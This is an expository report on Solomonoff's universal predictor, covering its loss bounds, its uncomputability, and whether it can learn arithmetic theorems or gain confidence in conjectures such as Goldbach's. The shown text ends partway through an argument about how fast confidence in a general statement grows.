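# Universal Induction and Mathematical Knowledge: Whether a Predictor over Computable Sequences Can Learn Theorems, and What Logical Omniscience Implies

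## What a universal predictor is and what it assigns probabilities to

Universal induction is a mathematical theory of a predictor that receives a sequence of bits one at a time and, before each bit, assigns probabilities to 0 and 1. Ray Solomonoff published the theory in 1964. Roughly, his predictor considers every sequence that a computer program could generate, gives more weight to those generated by shorter programs, and revises the weights by Bayes' rule as the bits arrive. The theory is usually called Solomonoff induction in the literature, and "universal predictor" is a convenient name for the predictor itself.

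A short program can list everything that follows from the usual axioms of arithmetic, so one might expect a universal predictor, which learns computable patterns, to learn theorems. But the predictor rests on ordinary probability theory, which assumes that a reasoner already believes every logical consequence of its beliefs (logical omniscience), and this seems to leave nothing to learn. Whether the predictor can come to know a theorem without a proof built into it depends heavily on what it is asked to predict and on what counts as knowing. Understanding either point requires a clear view of the predictor and a few notions from logic.

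### Predicting one bit at a time

The philosopher Tom Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, describes the set-up as repeated one-step prediction. The predictor has seen some bits and must give a probability distribution over the next one. The next bit then arrives, and the predictor receives a penalty. The standard penalty is the log loss, which is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability the predictor gave to the bit that came. If that probability was 1, the loss is zero; if it was 1/2, one bit; if 1/4, two bits; and if 0, the loss is infinite.

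A hypothesis here is a rule μ that gives every finite binary string x a number μ(x), the probability that the sequence begins with x. The empty string has probability 1, and the probabilities of a string's two one-bit continuations add up to the probability of the string: μ(x0) + μ(x1) = μ(x). The hypothesis that the bits are fair coin flips gives every string of length n the probability 2⁻ⁿ. The hypothesis that the sequence is a particular one, such as 101010..., gives probability 1 to every string that begins that sequence and 0 to all others.

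A Bayesian who does not know which hypothesis is right gives each one a prior weight and predicts with the weighted average of their predictions. For example, before seeing a run of 1s, the Bayesian might give weight 1/4 to the hypothesis that the sequence is all 1s, 1/4 to the hypothesis that it alternates 1010..., and 1/2 to the hypothesis that it comes from a fair coin.

| Seen so far | Weight of "all 1s" | Weight of "alternating" | Weight of "fair coin" | Probability that the next bit is 1 | Log loss when the 1 comes |
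|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 3/4 | 0.42 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1.00 |
| 11 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 5/6 | 0.26 |
| 111 | 4/5 | 0 | 1/5 | 9/10 | 0.15 |
| 1111 | 8/9 | 0 | 1/9 | 17/18 | 0.08 |

The losses on the five 1s add up to 1.91 bits, and the total stays under 2 however long the run continues. Successive predicted probabilities multiply to the probability of the whole string, so the losses add up to minus the base-2 logarithm of that probability. To get the mixture's probability for a string, we multiply the probability each of the three hypotheses gives it by that hypothesis's weight, and add the results. For a run of 1s, "all 1s" alone contributes 1/4 to this sum, so the total loss can't exceed minus the logarithm of 1/4, which is 2 bits.

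The argument holds whether or not "all 1s" is true, and whether or not the data are random. The mixture assigns the string 110 a probability of 1/16, a loss of 4 bits. The fair coin loses 3 bits, and the difference of one bit equals −log₂(1/2), where 1/2 is the coin's prior weight. Sterkenburg states the general result that, on every sequence, a mixture's total log loss exceeds that of any hypothesis in the pool by at most the negative logarithm of that hypothesis's prior weight.

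The pool limits this small predictor. On the sequence 001001001..., the first 0 eliminates both patterns. From then on, the mixture assigns probability 1/2 to each next bit and incurs a loss of one bit at every step, even though the pattern is obvious after a dozen bits.

### Solomonoff's mixture over programs

The remedy is to include everything computable. In *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I*, Solomonoff (1964) proposed four models of induction. One assigns prior probabilities to strings according to the lengths of the inputs that make a universal Turing machine print them. A universal Turing machine is an idealised computer that can run any program. Solomonoff acknowledges in the abstract that the paper has few rigorous results, and Sterkenburg credits Leonid Levin, a student of Andrei Kolmogorov, with making the framework exact around 1970.

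*The Application of Algorithmic Probability to Problems in Artificial Intelligence* (Solomonoff, 2013), much of which goes back to a 1984 workshop, explains the construction with coin flips. The machine has an input tape and an output tape that each move in only one direction, and a work tape that moves both ways. Someone flips a coin repeatedly and writes the results on the input tape as 1s and 0s. The machine runs these random bits as a program, and M(x) is the probability that the output begins with x.

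To write this as a sum, collect all the inputs that make the machine print x, possibly followed by more, and discard any input of which some shorter beginning already does the job. None of the remaining inputs is the beginning of another, so they are mutually exclusive results of the coin flips, and an input p with |p| bits comes up with probability 2 to the power −|p|. Hence

M(x) = the sum of 2^(−|p|) over these minimal programs p.

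A program of ten bits adds about a thousandth to M, and one of twenty bits adds about a millionth. A string of a million 1s has a very short program, so its M is fairly large. A string of a million bits without any regularity has no program much shorter than itself, so its M is extremely small. As in any mixture, the probability that a 1 follows x is M(x1) divided by M(x).

Unlike the hypotheses above, M is a semimeasure, which means that the probabilities of a string's two continuations can add up to less than the probability of the string itself. In a proper probability measure they would be equal. The difference arises because some programs print a few bits and then nothing more, typically after entering an endless loop. A program that prints 101 and then stalls counts towards M(101), but not towards M(1010) or M(1011). M(x0) + M(x1) is therefore in general less than M(x). To calculate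 the probability that the next bit is 1, Solomonoff divides M(x1) by M(x0) + M(x1), which redistributes the lost probability between the two continuations. This can only raise the probability of the bit that comes next, so any bound on the loss still holds.

The definition keeps the stalling programs because a program can list all machines of this type, but no program can list only the ones that go on printing. With the stalling ones included, a computer can at least approximate M from below. Some writers have tried to interpret the probability lost to stalling programs, for instance as the probability that the world ends. Sterkenburg is not persuaded, because one could code that event into the sequence like any other, and regards the semimeasure as mainly a formal necessity. That seems right, and nothing this report says about mathematics will depend on reading more into it.

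### The guarantee

M is in effect an enormous Bayesian mixture, so the reasoning about the run of 1s carries over. Let μ be any computable hypothesis, which means that a program can calculate μ(x) for every x to any desired accuracy. Some machine, when it runs on coin flips, prints strings with exactly the probabilities μ. The universal machine can imitate that machine once it has read a code for it, say of k bits. The coin flips spell out this code with probability 2⁻ᵏ, and from there on the output begins with x with probability μ(x). So, with c = 2⁻ᵏ,

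M(x) ≥ c · μ(x) for every string x.

This is what it means to say that M dominates μ. Now take minus the logarithm of both sides:

−log₂ M(x) ≤ −log₂ μ(x) + log₂(1/c).

The left side is the universal predictor's total log loss on x, and the right side is the loss of μ plus a constant, k bits. The universal predictor's total loss therefore never exceeds that of μ by more than k bits, for any sequence of any length.

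If the sequence is computable, some hypothesis gives every one of its beginnings probability 1 and so has zero loss. The universal predictor's total loss is then at most k bits. Suppose a 500-bit program can print the binary digits of π. The universal predictor then loses at most 500 bits over all the digits. Its loss grows by more than one bit each time it gives the right digit a probability below 1/2, so this must happen fewer than 500 times. Because the total loss is finite, its probability for the right digit must also approach 1. The bound doesn't limit when the errors occur, so one could follow a trillion good predictions.

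A related result, Solomonoff's bound, covers sequences that involve real chance. If a hypothesis with a description of b bits generates the data, the expected sum of the squared differences between its probabilities and the universal predictor's stays below b ln √2, about 0.35b, over any number of bits. Solomonoff notes that with conventional statistics the corresponding error grows with the logarithm of the number of observations. Vitányi writes in *A General System for Machine Learning* that a single universal distribution can therefore replace any computable prior and give almost the same predictions.

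The constant k depends on the choice of universal machine. For two machines chosen in advance, the difference stays bounded because each can simulate the other. But as Sterkenburg points out, if the sequence is fixed first and the machines are chosen afterwards, the ratio between the two probabilities can be anything. This matters for mathematics because one could design a machine on which the one-bit program "1" prints a long table of theorems. The resulting predictor would do very well on that table, but only because its designer already knew the theorems. Results about learning mathematics are therefore interesting only if they hold for every universal machine, or at least for machines that nobody has rigged in this way.

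Sterkenburg also doubts that the preference for short programs, which many admirers of the theory consider central, contributes to the guarantee. One can obtain the same class of predictors from mixtures that nobody would describe in terms of program length, and the guarantee comes from domination. The derivation above partly supports him, because it needs the weight of μ to be positive but does not depend on where that weight came from.

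The inequality compares the predictor only with computable hypotheses. It still holds on a sequence that no program can print, but it may guarantee very little there, because every computable hypothesis may keep accumulating losses forever. For data from the physical world, one can argue that nature is computable, though Sterkenburg finds that claim hard to evaluate. But mathematics contains precisely defined sequences that are certainly not computable.

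### Halting, and why no program computes M

The classic example of a well-defined sequence that no program prints comes from the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program, run on a given input, ever stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program answers this correctly in every case. (If one did, we could write a second program that runs the first on the second's own code and then does the opposite of what the first predicts.) Such a test would settle Goldbach's conjecture, which says that every even number from 4 up is the sum of two primes, because a program that checks these numbers in order and stops at the first exception runs forever exactly if the conjecture is true. To get the sequence, we number all programs and write a 1 for each that halts and a 0 for each that does not. Every bit has a definite value, but no program prints the sequence, since it could then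 be used to solve the halting problem.

The same obstacle prevents anyone from calculating M. One can run all programs side by side, a few steps each in turn, and add a program's weight to a running total once its output begins with x. The total rises towards M(x), but nobody can tell how much is still missing, since a program that has printed nothing for a billion steps may yet print x. The predictions are harder to approximate, because both parts of the ratio M(x1)/M(x) are estimated by rising totals, so the estimated ratio can go up or down. The estimates eventually converge to the right value, but one can never tell that the current estimate is close. Values that can be approximated in this way are called limit-computable. Sterkenburg shows that the predictions are not even computable from below, and Hilary Putnam's diagonal argument of 1963 rules out any computable predictor that succeeds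 on all computable sequences.

Solomonoff regarded M's incomputability as a consequence of its completeness, since a method that is sure to find any describable regularity cannot be computable. However long a search has failed, ten more minutes might still turn up a regularity. He proposed using approximations. Cutting every program off after a fixed number of steps gives a predictor that can run on a computer, but Sterkenburg stresses that any such version loses the property that made M attractive, its reliability on all computable sequences.

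### Sentences, proofs and truth

The discussion so far has concerned bits, but theorems are sentences. In logic, a sentence of arithmetic is a statement in a fixed symbolic language that is true or false of the natural numbers as it stands. For example, "there is a prime larger than 100" is a sentence when written in symbols, but "x is prime" is not, because its truth depends on the value of x.

A formal theory consists of axioms that a program can recognise and mechanical rules for deriving further statements. The standard example is Peano arithmetic, or PA. Its axioms describe zero, the next number after each number, addition and multiplication. They also include the principle of induction: if a property holds of 0, and holds of n + 1 whenever it holds of n, then it holds of every natural number. A typical rule is modus ponens, which derives "B" from "A" and "if A then B".

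A proof is a finite list of statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule. In the proof that 1 + 1 = 2, S means "the number after", so 1 is S0 and 2 is SS0. One axiom of PA gives S0 + S0 = S(S0 + 0), another gives S0 + 0 = S0, and substituting the second equation into the first gives S0 + S0 = SS0.

A theorem of PA is a sentence that has such a proof. Because a program can check a proof line by line, a program can also list all the theorems, by going through every possible text in order of length and printing the last line of each one that is a proof. The theorems therefore form a computably enumerable set. Every theorem eventually appears on the list, but if a sentence is not a theorem, someone waiting for it will wait forever. No program can correctly determine, for every sentence, whether it is provable in PA. Sterkenburg (2018), in *Universal Prediction*,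 recounts how Turing proved the corresponding result for first-order logic, the logic in which PA is written, by showing that a test for provability would yield a test for halting, which cannot exist.

Whether a statement is true is a separate question from whether PA proves it. Goldbach's conjecture is true if every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, whether or not PA proves it. The conjecture is a universal arithmetical statement, a claim that every natural number passes some mechanical test. If such a statement is false, it has a counterexample that can be verified in PA by a finite calculation. Checking numbers one by one can never prove a true statement of this kind, and a proof in PA may or may not exist.

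Kurt Gödel's first incompleteness theorem (1931) shows that such proofs do not always exist. If PA is consistent, meaning that it does not prove a contradiction, then there is a sentence that it neither proves nor refutes. The same is true of every consistent formal theory that contains enough arithmetic. Gödel constructed a sentence that is true exactly if PA has no proof of it. If PA is consistent, it does not prove this sentence, so the sentence is true.

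The halting problem also shows that PA has a gap of this sort. Suppose PA proved every true sentence of the form "this program never halts", and no false ones. Then we could decide whether any program halts by running it while searching for a PA proof that it never halts, since one of the two would eventually succeed. No such procedure exists. So, if PA proves no false sentences of this form, there is a program that runs forever but that PA cannot prove runs forever. Adding the missing sentence as an axiom produces a theory that has other gaps of the same kind.

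### Bits in place of sentences

*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) compares induction and deduction in a table, where the prior corresponds to the axioms of a particular theory, Bayes' rule to modus ponens, and posterior beliefs to theorems. The analogy is helpful, but it does not combine induction and deduction into one system, and in particular it does not supply a probability for a theorem.

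M is a function of strings of bits. If we encode a sentence as bits, M's value for it is the probability that a random program's output begins with that encoding. Both "2+2=4" and "2+2=5" have positive values, since short programs can print either one. M's values for a sentence and its negation don't have to add up to 1, whereas the probabilities of their being true do.

Solomonoff classed theorem proving as an inversion problem rather than a prediction problem. In an inversion problem, one has a program and a desired output and looks for an input that produces it. Here the program checks whether a text is a valid proof of a given theorem, and the task is to find a text that it accepts. A probability distribution over candidate proofs guides the search. If it assigns probability p to a correct proof, and generating and testing that proof takes time t, his procedure finds a proof in less than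 2t/p. The scheme assigns no probability to the sentence one is trying to prove.

A universal predictor therefore assigns no probability to a theorem until somebody encodes mathematics as a sequence of bits for it to predict. Some of the many possible encodings produce computable sequences, to which the guarantee applies in full, while others produce uncomputable ones, such as the sequence recording whether each program halts.

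## What it would mean for a predictor to know a theorem

A universal predictor outputs only probabilities for bits. To ask whether it can know a theorem, we have to specify which bits it sees and which of its probabilities would count as knowledge. People use "know" in several different senses here, and it is easy to mistake a proof about one for a proof about another.

### Four senses of knowing

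Someone who knows a theorem might be able to do any of these:

1. predict its instances, such as whether the next even number is a sum of two primes;
2. give a high probability to the general statement;
3. give a high probability to the statement's being provable, for example in PA;
4. produce a proof.

Goldbach's conjecture shows how predicting instances differs from believing the general statement. By 2013 computers had checked every even number up to 4 × 10¹⁸, about 2 × 10¹⁸ cases, and found no exception. Almost anyone would bet heavily on the next case. But a predictor can be that confident about every next case and still give the conjecture probability 0. Laplace's rule of succession, a classical formula for predicting from past successes, behaves in this way. After n successes and no failures, it gives another success the probability (n + 1)/(n + 2), which here is extremely close to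 1. For the next m cases all to succeed, it gives (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). That is only about 1/2 for the next 2 × 10¹⁸ cases, and it sinks towards 0 as m grows. (A universal predictor avoids this, because it reserves a fixed share of its prior for the program that prints 1s forever.)

A mathematician can also coherently assign different probabilities to a statement's being true and to its being provable. Suppose a mathematician is certain that PA is consistent, thinks Goldbach's conjecture 95% likely to be true, and thinks it 80% likely to have a proof in PA. If the conjecture is false, PA can verify a counterexample, so a consistent PA does not prove the conjecture. The probability of a proof therefore can't exceed the probability of truth, and the 15% difference is the probability that the conjecture is true but PA cannot prove it. The difference is much larger for the sentence "PA is consistent".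 A mathematician who trusts PA gives this sentence a probability near 1, but gives a probability near 0 to PA's proving it, because Gödel's second incompleteness theorem shows that a consistent PA cannot prove its own consistency.

Fermat's Last Theorem states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published a proof in 1995. Most people who are sure of the theorem have never worked through the proof and could not reproduce it. They know the theorem in the first three senses but not the fourth, at least if "provable" means provable by the ordinary methods of mathematicians. Wiles's published proof uses methods that go beyond PA. Logicians have mostly expected PA to suffice, but the published proof does not establish this, so someone could master it and still be less than certain that Fermat's Last Theorem is a theorem of PA.

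Someone can also hold a correct proof without being sure that it is correct. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, produced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, with the company's model Claude. He posted it on 20 November 2026. According to the Hindustan Times article *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*, the proof consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check proofs, and two independent groups confirmed it the next day. Before that confirmation, the Oxford mathematician James Maynard said he would be "98 or 99 percent certain", in a news report reproduced in the blog post *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* He considered Lean robust, but warned that one has to make sure the code proves the intended statement. In the same report, Brian Conrad of Stanford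 objected that Alpöge had released a proof he did not fully understand.

Conrad's complaint implies a stricter standard than any of the four. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician whom Fortune (2026) interviewed about an earlier result of Alpöge's, described understanding as making something "fit in your brain" so well that you could regenerate the result from the idea. If someone tells him that 131 times 137 is four million, he can reject it without calculating, because he knows that the product of two odd numbers is odd. The theory of prediction has no measure of understanding in this sense.

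### Four ways to turn mathematics into a sequence

What a predictor can learn also depends on how somebody has encoded the mathematics.

| What the bits record | Can a program print the sequence? | Who could supply the bits |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Whether each instance of a statement holds | Yes | Anyone with a computer |
| (b) Whether each sentence is a theorem of PA | No | Nobody, if the bits must come in order |
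| (c) The theorems of PA, in the order a proof search finds them | Yes | Anyone with a computer |
| (d) Observations of a world that contains mathematicians | Unknown | A camera, a microphone or a library |

For Goldbach's conjecture, the first bit of sequence (a) records whether 4 is a sum of two primes, the second does the same for 6, and so on. A program can work out each bit by trying a finite number of pairs, so the sequence is computable whether or not the conjecture is true. If the conjecture fails at some enormous number, the program will print a 0 there. For Fermat's Last Theorem, a program can list all choices of a, b, c and n in a fixed order and write a 1 whenever the two sides of the equation differ.

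With sequence (b), the predictor's probability for bit N would be a probability that sentence N is provable. But no program prints this sequence, because no program decides provability in PA. A person supplying the bits in order can write a 1 after finding a proof and, if PA is consistent, a 0 after finding a refutation, but will eventually get stuck on a sentence that has neither.

One response is to deliver them out of order. In *Using the universal prior for logical uncertainty (retracted)*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cousin_it (2018) pointed out that M is a probability distribution over whole sequences, so one can update it on "the seventh bit is 1" without specifying the first six. A computer searches through the proofs of PA by increasing length, and sends the predictor a 1 for bit N when it proves sentence N, or a 0 when it disproves it. All the data then come from a process that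 anyone can run. The hope was that the predictor would learn general shortcuts (if A is provable, and so is "if A then B", then B is provable) and predict bits long before the search settled them.

Another user, Vanessa Kosoy, asked which result supported this. The theorem she knew of covered predicting a bit after seeing all the bits before it, but not arbitrary relations between bits. cousin_it agreed that the claim was unproved, though not refuted, and retracted it. Wei Dai had a different worry, which would remain even if the learning worked. A short program could search all proofs up to a length such as 10¹⁰⁰, then print 1 for each sentence it had proved, 0 for each it had disproved, and the result of a coin toss for the rest. This program fits all the data that the scheme could ever supply in practice, and it's hard to think of a different kind of program that is about as short and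 does as well. After enough updating, the predictor would consist almost entirely of programs like this one, which Wei Dai considered useless both conceptually and in practice. cousin_it was less troubled and suggested first seeing whether the approach works at all, then switching to a prior that favours fast programs.

Sequence (c) avoids the difficulty by recording only successes. It is the binary output of the program that lists the theorems of PA, so the predictor's total loss over the infinite list is at most the length of that program. This bound covers theorems that no human has considered. If the program also prints each proof in full, predicting the sequence well amounts to writing proofs, which is close to the fourth sense of knowing.

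But predicting the next theorem on a list is different from telling whether a sentence we choose is a theorem. If Goldbach's conjecture isn't among the first trillion theorems on the list, it may be the next one, or it may never appear.

Sequence (d) needs no prepared data. The predictor observes the world or its journals, and encounters mathematics through the behaviour of mathematicians and their computers. Whether such a sequence is computable depends on physics, but Solomonoff's bound on the expected error also holds if the sequence follows a computable probabilistic law. With enough data, it would predict that textbooks call Fermat's Last Theorem a theorem. It would also predict mathematicians' usual mistakes, since its task is to predict what they write, whether or not it is true. Wei Dai considered a deliberate version of this, in which one updates M on a human mathematician's probability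 estimates for various statements. He suspected that after a while this might just pick out that particular human from the space of all programs. That would be an achievement, but the predictor's probabilities for mathematical statements would then be about as accurate as that person's.

### Whether the proof was there from the start

There is a natural argument that a universal predictor can never learn a theorem, and can at most bring out one that was already in it:

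1. The hypotheses of a universal predictor are programs.
2. A program gives the right answers to a mathematical question only if it contains the reason why they are right, that is, a proof.
3. Every program is in the mixture before the first bit arrives.
4. Therefore, if the predictor comes to give the right answers, the proof was in it from the start.

The first and third premises hold by construction, but the third implies less than it seems to. The mixture also contains programs that print "2+2=5" and every other falsehood, with no labels to distinguish them from the programs that print truths. In the same sense, a predictor that learns the tides contained the tide tables from the start. Data shift weight from some programs to others, which is what learning means for a Bayesian.

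The second premise is the one that carries the argument, and it runs together three kinds of program.

Some programs contain only the answer, without any reason for it. The instruction "print 1 forever" takes perhaps twenty bits, and if Goldbach's conjecture is true, it gets every bit of sequence (a) right. It would do equally well if the conjecture were true but had no proof in PA, in which case the program could not contain a PA proof. The second premise is therefore false for predicting instances. A table that stores one bit for each sentence also contains answers without reasons, though it has to grow with the number of sentences.

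Other programs store the text of the proof, check it and print the verdict. The argument seems to be about this kind of program, which can be very long. At 40 characters a line and 8 bits a character, 17 million lines of Lean take up more than 5 billion bits before any compression.

A third sort of program contains only axioms, rules of inference and a search loop. For PA, a rough estimate of its length is 10,000 bits, or a little over a kilobyte. The axioms of PA and of first-order logic come to about fifteen formulas or patterns of formulas. At some twenty symbols each and four bits per symbol, they need 15 × 20 × 4 = 1,200 bits. The code for checking a proof is longer, mainly because it has to substitute terms for variables correctly. Five hundred instructions of 16 bits each would make 8,000 bits. A loop that runs through all texts in order of length adds a few hundred. The estimate could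 easily be off by a factor of several in either direction, and it varies with the universal machine, but nothing below depends on the exact figure.

This program finds every theorem of PA, including theorems whose shortest proofs would not fit on all the paper on Earth. Its length does not grow with the number of theorems or the length of their proofs. Proofs need not be stored, because the program can find a proof of a particular theorem if it is given the statement and made to stop at the first proof of it. A theorem that takes a thousand bits to state therefore has a proof that can be specified in about 11,000 bits, even if the proof itself is billions of bits long. The universal predictor weights programs by length and ignores how long they run, so it treats the whole proof as only about 10,000 bits more complex than the statement.

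In the discussion of cousin_it's proposal, Charlie Steiner made a similar comparison, with the caveat that he was not sure of the details. A table of N mathematical results has a length proportional to N and is fast to read. The shortest general program has a length that grows only like the logarithm of N, but its running time grows faster than any computable function. (The logarithm is enough because, if one knows how many of the first N sentences are theorems, one can search until that many have turned up and then declare the rest unprovable.)

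Does the search program "contain the reason"? Its axioms imply the theorem, so in one sense it does. But that is only what it means to be a theorem, and it's equally true of a student who has learned the axioms and never heard of Fermat. If "contain" means that the text of the proof is somewhere in the program, then the search program does not contain it, and the second premise fails again. The argument gets its force from sliding between the two meanings. (The search program can also regenerate any proof from a few ideas, as Buzzard asks of someone who understands. It does so by trying everything, which suggests that he had more than regeneration in mind.)

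The argument is still right that the ability to predict theorems must come from somewhere. M's definition gives every program unlimited time, including time to search for proofs. A learner that runs on an actual computer doesn't have unlimited time, so it must be given something beforehand. Zimmermann and Cremers, in *Making Solomonoff Induction Effective or You Can Learn What You Can Bound*, study computable versions of the predictor that rely on an axiom system. They prove that such a version can learn a bit sequence if some function grows faster than the running time of the program generating the sequence, and the axiom system proves that a computer can calculate this function for every input. The axioms are there to bound the waiting time and don't have to include any theorem of the sequence itself. This requirement is modest for sequence (c), because trivial theorems have proofs at nearly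 every length. The search therefore never waits long for its next success, and PA can easily prove a bound on the wait.

### An exchange about the Riemann Hypothesis

The difference between M and something a computer could run also divides the two sides in an old LessWrong discussion, *reply to benelliott about Popper issues*. The thread began as a dispute between followers of Karl Popper, who held that evidence can refute theories but never support them, and defenders of Bayesian reasoning. One commenter listed the Bayesian view's inability to handle uncertainty about unproved mathematical truths as one of its weaknesses. The commenter later added that a predictor of symbols has no opinion on whether the Riemann Hypothesis, then an open question, is true.

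A defender answered that one could formalise mathematics and treat the uncertainty as being about how a proof-searching machine will behave. He saw no reason why a Solomonoff machine that can give a 50% probability to rain tomorrow could not give one to the Riemann Hypothesis. An opponent replied that one can write a program that halts if and only if the hypothesis is true, so a system using Solomonoff induction must first recognise whether this program halts. (The natural program instead looks for a counterexample and halts if the hypothesis is false, but this doesn't affect his argument.) The opponent also noted that the standard results assume unlimited computing power, and that many of them may not hold without it.

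The defender held that the machine would have to recognise this only as a human mathematician does, by examining an internal model of the mathematical object that is not equivalent to the object itself. He compared this to a computer that adds 3 and 5 by displaying three apples and five apples on a screen and then counting them by sight. Someone then asked whether "Solomonoff AI" meant a computable approximation, because the Solomonoff prior "just does solve the halting problem", which is a standard proof that the prior is uncomputable. The defender answered that the programmer would need to have solved the halting problem to put the prior into the machine, but that the machine itself would not be solving it. His opponent found this confused, since Turing's theorem limits what programs can do, not what programmers can do.

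The opponent is right about the ideal M. For any program p, let q be a program that runs p and prints a 1 if p halts. If p halts, q contributes 2^(−|q|) to M(1), where |q| is the length of q in bits. Someone who knew M(1) exactly could compute approximations from below until they came within less than 2^(−|q|) of it. If q had printed nothing by then, p would never halt, because q's contribution would push the total above M(1). If p searches for counterexamples to the Riemann Hypothesis, which was still open in November 2026, knowing M(1) would be enough to settle it.

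The defender's remarks make sense for a machine with limited computing resources. It can't compute M(1), but it can assign 50% to the hypothesis without solving anything equivalent to the halting problem, much as Maynard arrived at 98 or 99% without finishing checking the proof. The defender also claimed less than his opponents thought. He said that his picture would not help anyone build such a machine, and that he was rejecting only one argument against Bayesian AI, that it could give no probabilities for mathematical statements. But he didn't explain where the 50% comes from or what would make it better than 10%. M's guarantees don't explain this either, because they don't carry over to its approximations.

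Elsewhere in the thread, the commenter who had raised the problem of mathematics doubted that useful approximations to M exist. He compared M with the busy beaver function, which measures how much a halting program of a given size can do. That function outgrows every computable function, so any computable estimate of it ends up far too small. A supporter of approximation replied that Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program for a string, is also uncomputable, yet the file compressor PKZIP estimates it well enough for many applications. The comparison with the busy beaver seems only partly fair. Both functions can be approximated from below without ever knowing how much is missing, but M's values lie between 0 and 1, so an estimate can't be wrong by an astronomical amount, although it can be thousands of times too small. PKZIP's success is little reason to expect useful approximations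 in mathematics, however, because PKZIP exploits repetition and uneven symbol frequencies and would not detect that a long string of digits was π. Different computable approximations to M need not agree even in the long run, so the probability that a Solomonoff machine with limited resources gives to the Riemann Hypothesis is undefined until someone specifies the machine and the data it has been given.

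## Believing a general statement from its checked instances

A general statement has a well-defined probability if we fix the predictor as the ideal M, with unlimited computing time, and the data as sequence (a). For Goldbach's conjecture, bit n of that sequence is 1 if the even number 2n + 2 is the sum of two primes, and every bit anyone has computed is 1. The conjecture is true exactly if the run of 1s never ends, so its probability is the probability M gives to an endless run.

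### Confidence without a proof

The notation 1ⁿ means a run of n 1s, so M(1ⁿ) is the probability that a random program's output begins with at least n 1s. This probability cannot rise as n grows, because an output that begins with a longer run also begins with the shorter one. It cannot fall to 0 either, because the 20-bit program "print 1 forever" contributes 2⁻²⁰ (about one in a million) to M(1ⁿ) for every n. Since M(1ⁿ) never rises and never falls below 2⁻²⁰, it approaches a limit c, which is the probability that a random program prints 1s forever.

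After n 1s, the probability that all the remaining bits are 1s too is

P(all 1s, given 1ⁿ) = c / M(1ⁿ).

As n grows, M(1ⁿ) approaches c, so the ratio c/M(1ⁿ) approaches 1. The ratio starts at c, which may be little more than one in a million, and doubles each time M(1ⁿ) halves, which can happen at most 20 times.

Marcus Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, proves this for any sequence that has positive weight in a Bayesian mixture. He applies it to the old puzzle in the philosophy of science of how sightings of black ravens can support the claim that all ravens are black. Laplace's rule gives the general claim probability 0 however many black ravens are seen. Hutter's simplest repair puts half the prior on "always 1" and half on Laplace's rule. After n 1s, the general claim then has probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). Any positive prior is therefore enough, and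 M has the advantage of giving one to every computable sequence, so nobody has to pick out the interesting patterns beforehand.

This also applies to statements that are not universal. Let bit n be 1 if n and n + 2 are both prime, and 0 otherwise. A program can print this sequence, so M's probability for the sequence tends to 1 as the bits arrive. Its probability for any true statement about the sequence therefore also tends to 1, including the true answer to whether it contains infinitely many 1s, which no finite number of bits could verify or refute. But nobody could calculate the probability of that answer from M, because doing so would require knowing which programs print infinitely many 1s.

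The Goldbach calculation relies on only one program, which contains no proof, so the result does not depend on whether PA can prove the conjecture. The same is true for the statement that PA is consistent, which PA cannot prove if it is consistent. Let bit n be 0 if the nth possible text is a PA proof of a contradiction, and 1 otherwise. If PA is consistent, every bit is 1, and M's probability that the 1s continue forever tends to 1 as more bits are observed. A logical inductor, described in a later section, instead converges to a probability strictly between 0 and 1 for such a statement.

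In this way the predictor becomes confident in a regularity without learning why it holds. Suppose we replace Goldbach's conjecture with the statement that n² + n is always even. This has a one-line proof, because n² + n = n(n + 1), and one of two neighbouring numbers is even. The bits are the same run of 1s, so at every stage M is exactly as confident in this trivial theorem as in a conjecture that dates from 1742.

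### The next case and all later cases

How fast the confidence grows depends on whether we ask about the next bit or about all of them. For the next bit, Hutter derives a rate in terms of K(n), the length in bits of the shortest program that prints the number n and stops:

M(0 | 1ⁿ) ≈ 2^(−K(n)), up to a constant factor.

The left side is the probability that a 0 follows n 1s. It can't be much smaller than the right side, because a program can produce 1ⁿ0 by reading a description of n, printing n 1s and then printing a 0. Such a program needs K(n) bits plus a fixed overhead. The left side can't be much larger either. No sequence begins with more than one of the strings 0, 10, 110, 1110 and so on, so M's probabilities for them add up to at most 1. A program can also approximate these probabilities from below, so a standard theorem about codes gives a description of n that is about −log₂ M(1ⁿ0)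 bits long. K(n) is the length of the shortest description, so it exceeds this by at most a constant. Dividing by M(1ⁿ), which lies between c and 1, only changes the constant.

For most n, K(n) is at least log₂ n, so the probability that the next case fails is at most about 1/n, which is roughly what Laplace's rule gives, or less. For Goldbach's conjecture, *A Lock-Free, Fully GPU-Resident Architecture for the Verification of Goldbach's Conjecture* (2026) still uses Oliveira e Silva, Herzog and Pardi's verification up to 4 × 10¹⁸ as the benchmark. The conjecture concerns only even numbers, so n is about 2 × 10¹⁸. The shortest description of a typical number of that size is about 61 to 73 bits long, so the probability that the next case fails is between 10⁻²² and 5 × 10⁻¹⁹, times the unknown constant.

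M gives a failure at 2²⁰ a higher probability than a failure at a patternless number of about the same size, because 2²⁰ has a short description. Hutter concedes that this looks odd, but he points out that people did expect software to fail on 1 January 2000. He adds that the effect averages out when we don't know exactly where a sequence began, as with ravens or sunrises, but in arithmetic we do know. The first even number above the Goldbach record corresponds to bit 2 × 10¹⁸, a round number, so M gives it a much higher chance of failure than most of its neighbours, although a number theorist would see no reason for the difference. However, the probabilities of a first failure at each n add up to at most 1, so M can make only a few large mistakes of this kind.

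The conjecture is true only if every later bit is a 1. If each case has a 10⁻²² chance of being a 0, the chance of at least one 0 in the next 2 × 10¹⁸ cases is about one in 5,000. Each further doubling of the range adds almost as much as the one before, without end. Jörg Richstein's 2001 check reached 4 × 10¹⁴, and the present record is 10,000 times higher, which is only about 13 doublings.

The chance of some later failure shrinks more slowly than any computable function that falls steadily to 0. To see why, suppose that f is such a function and that, after n 1s, the chance of any later failure is below f(n).

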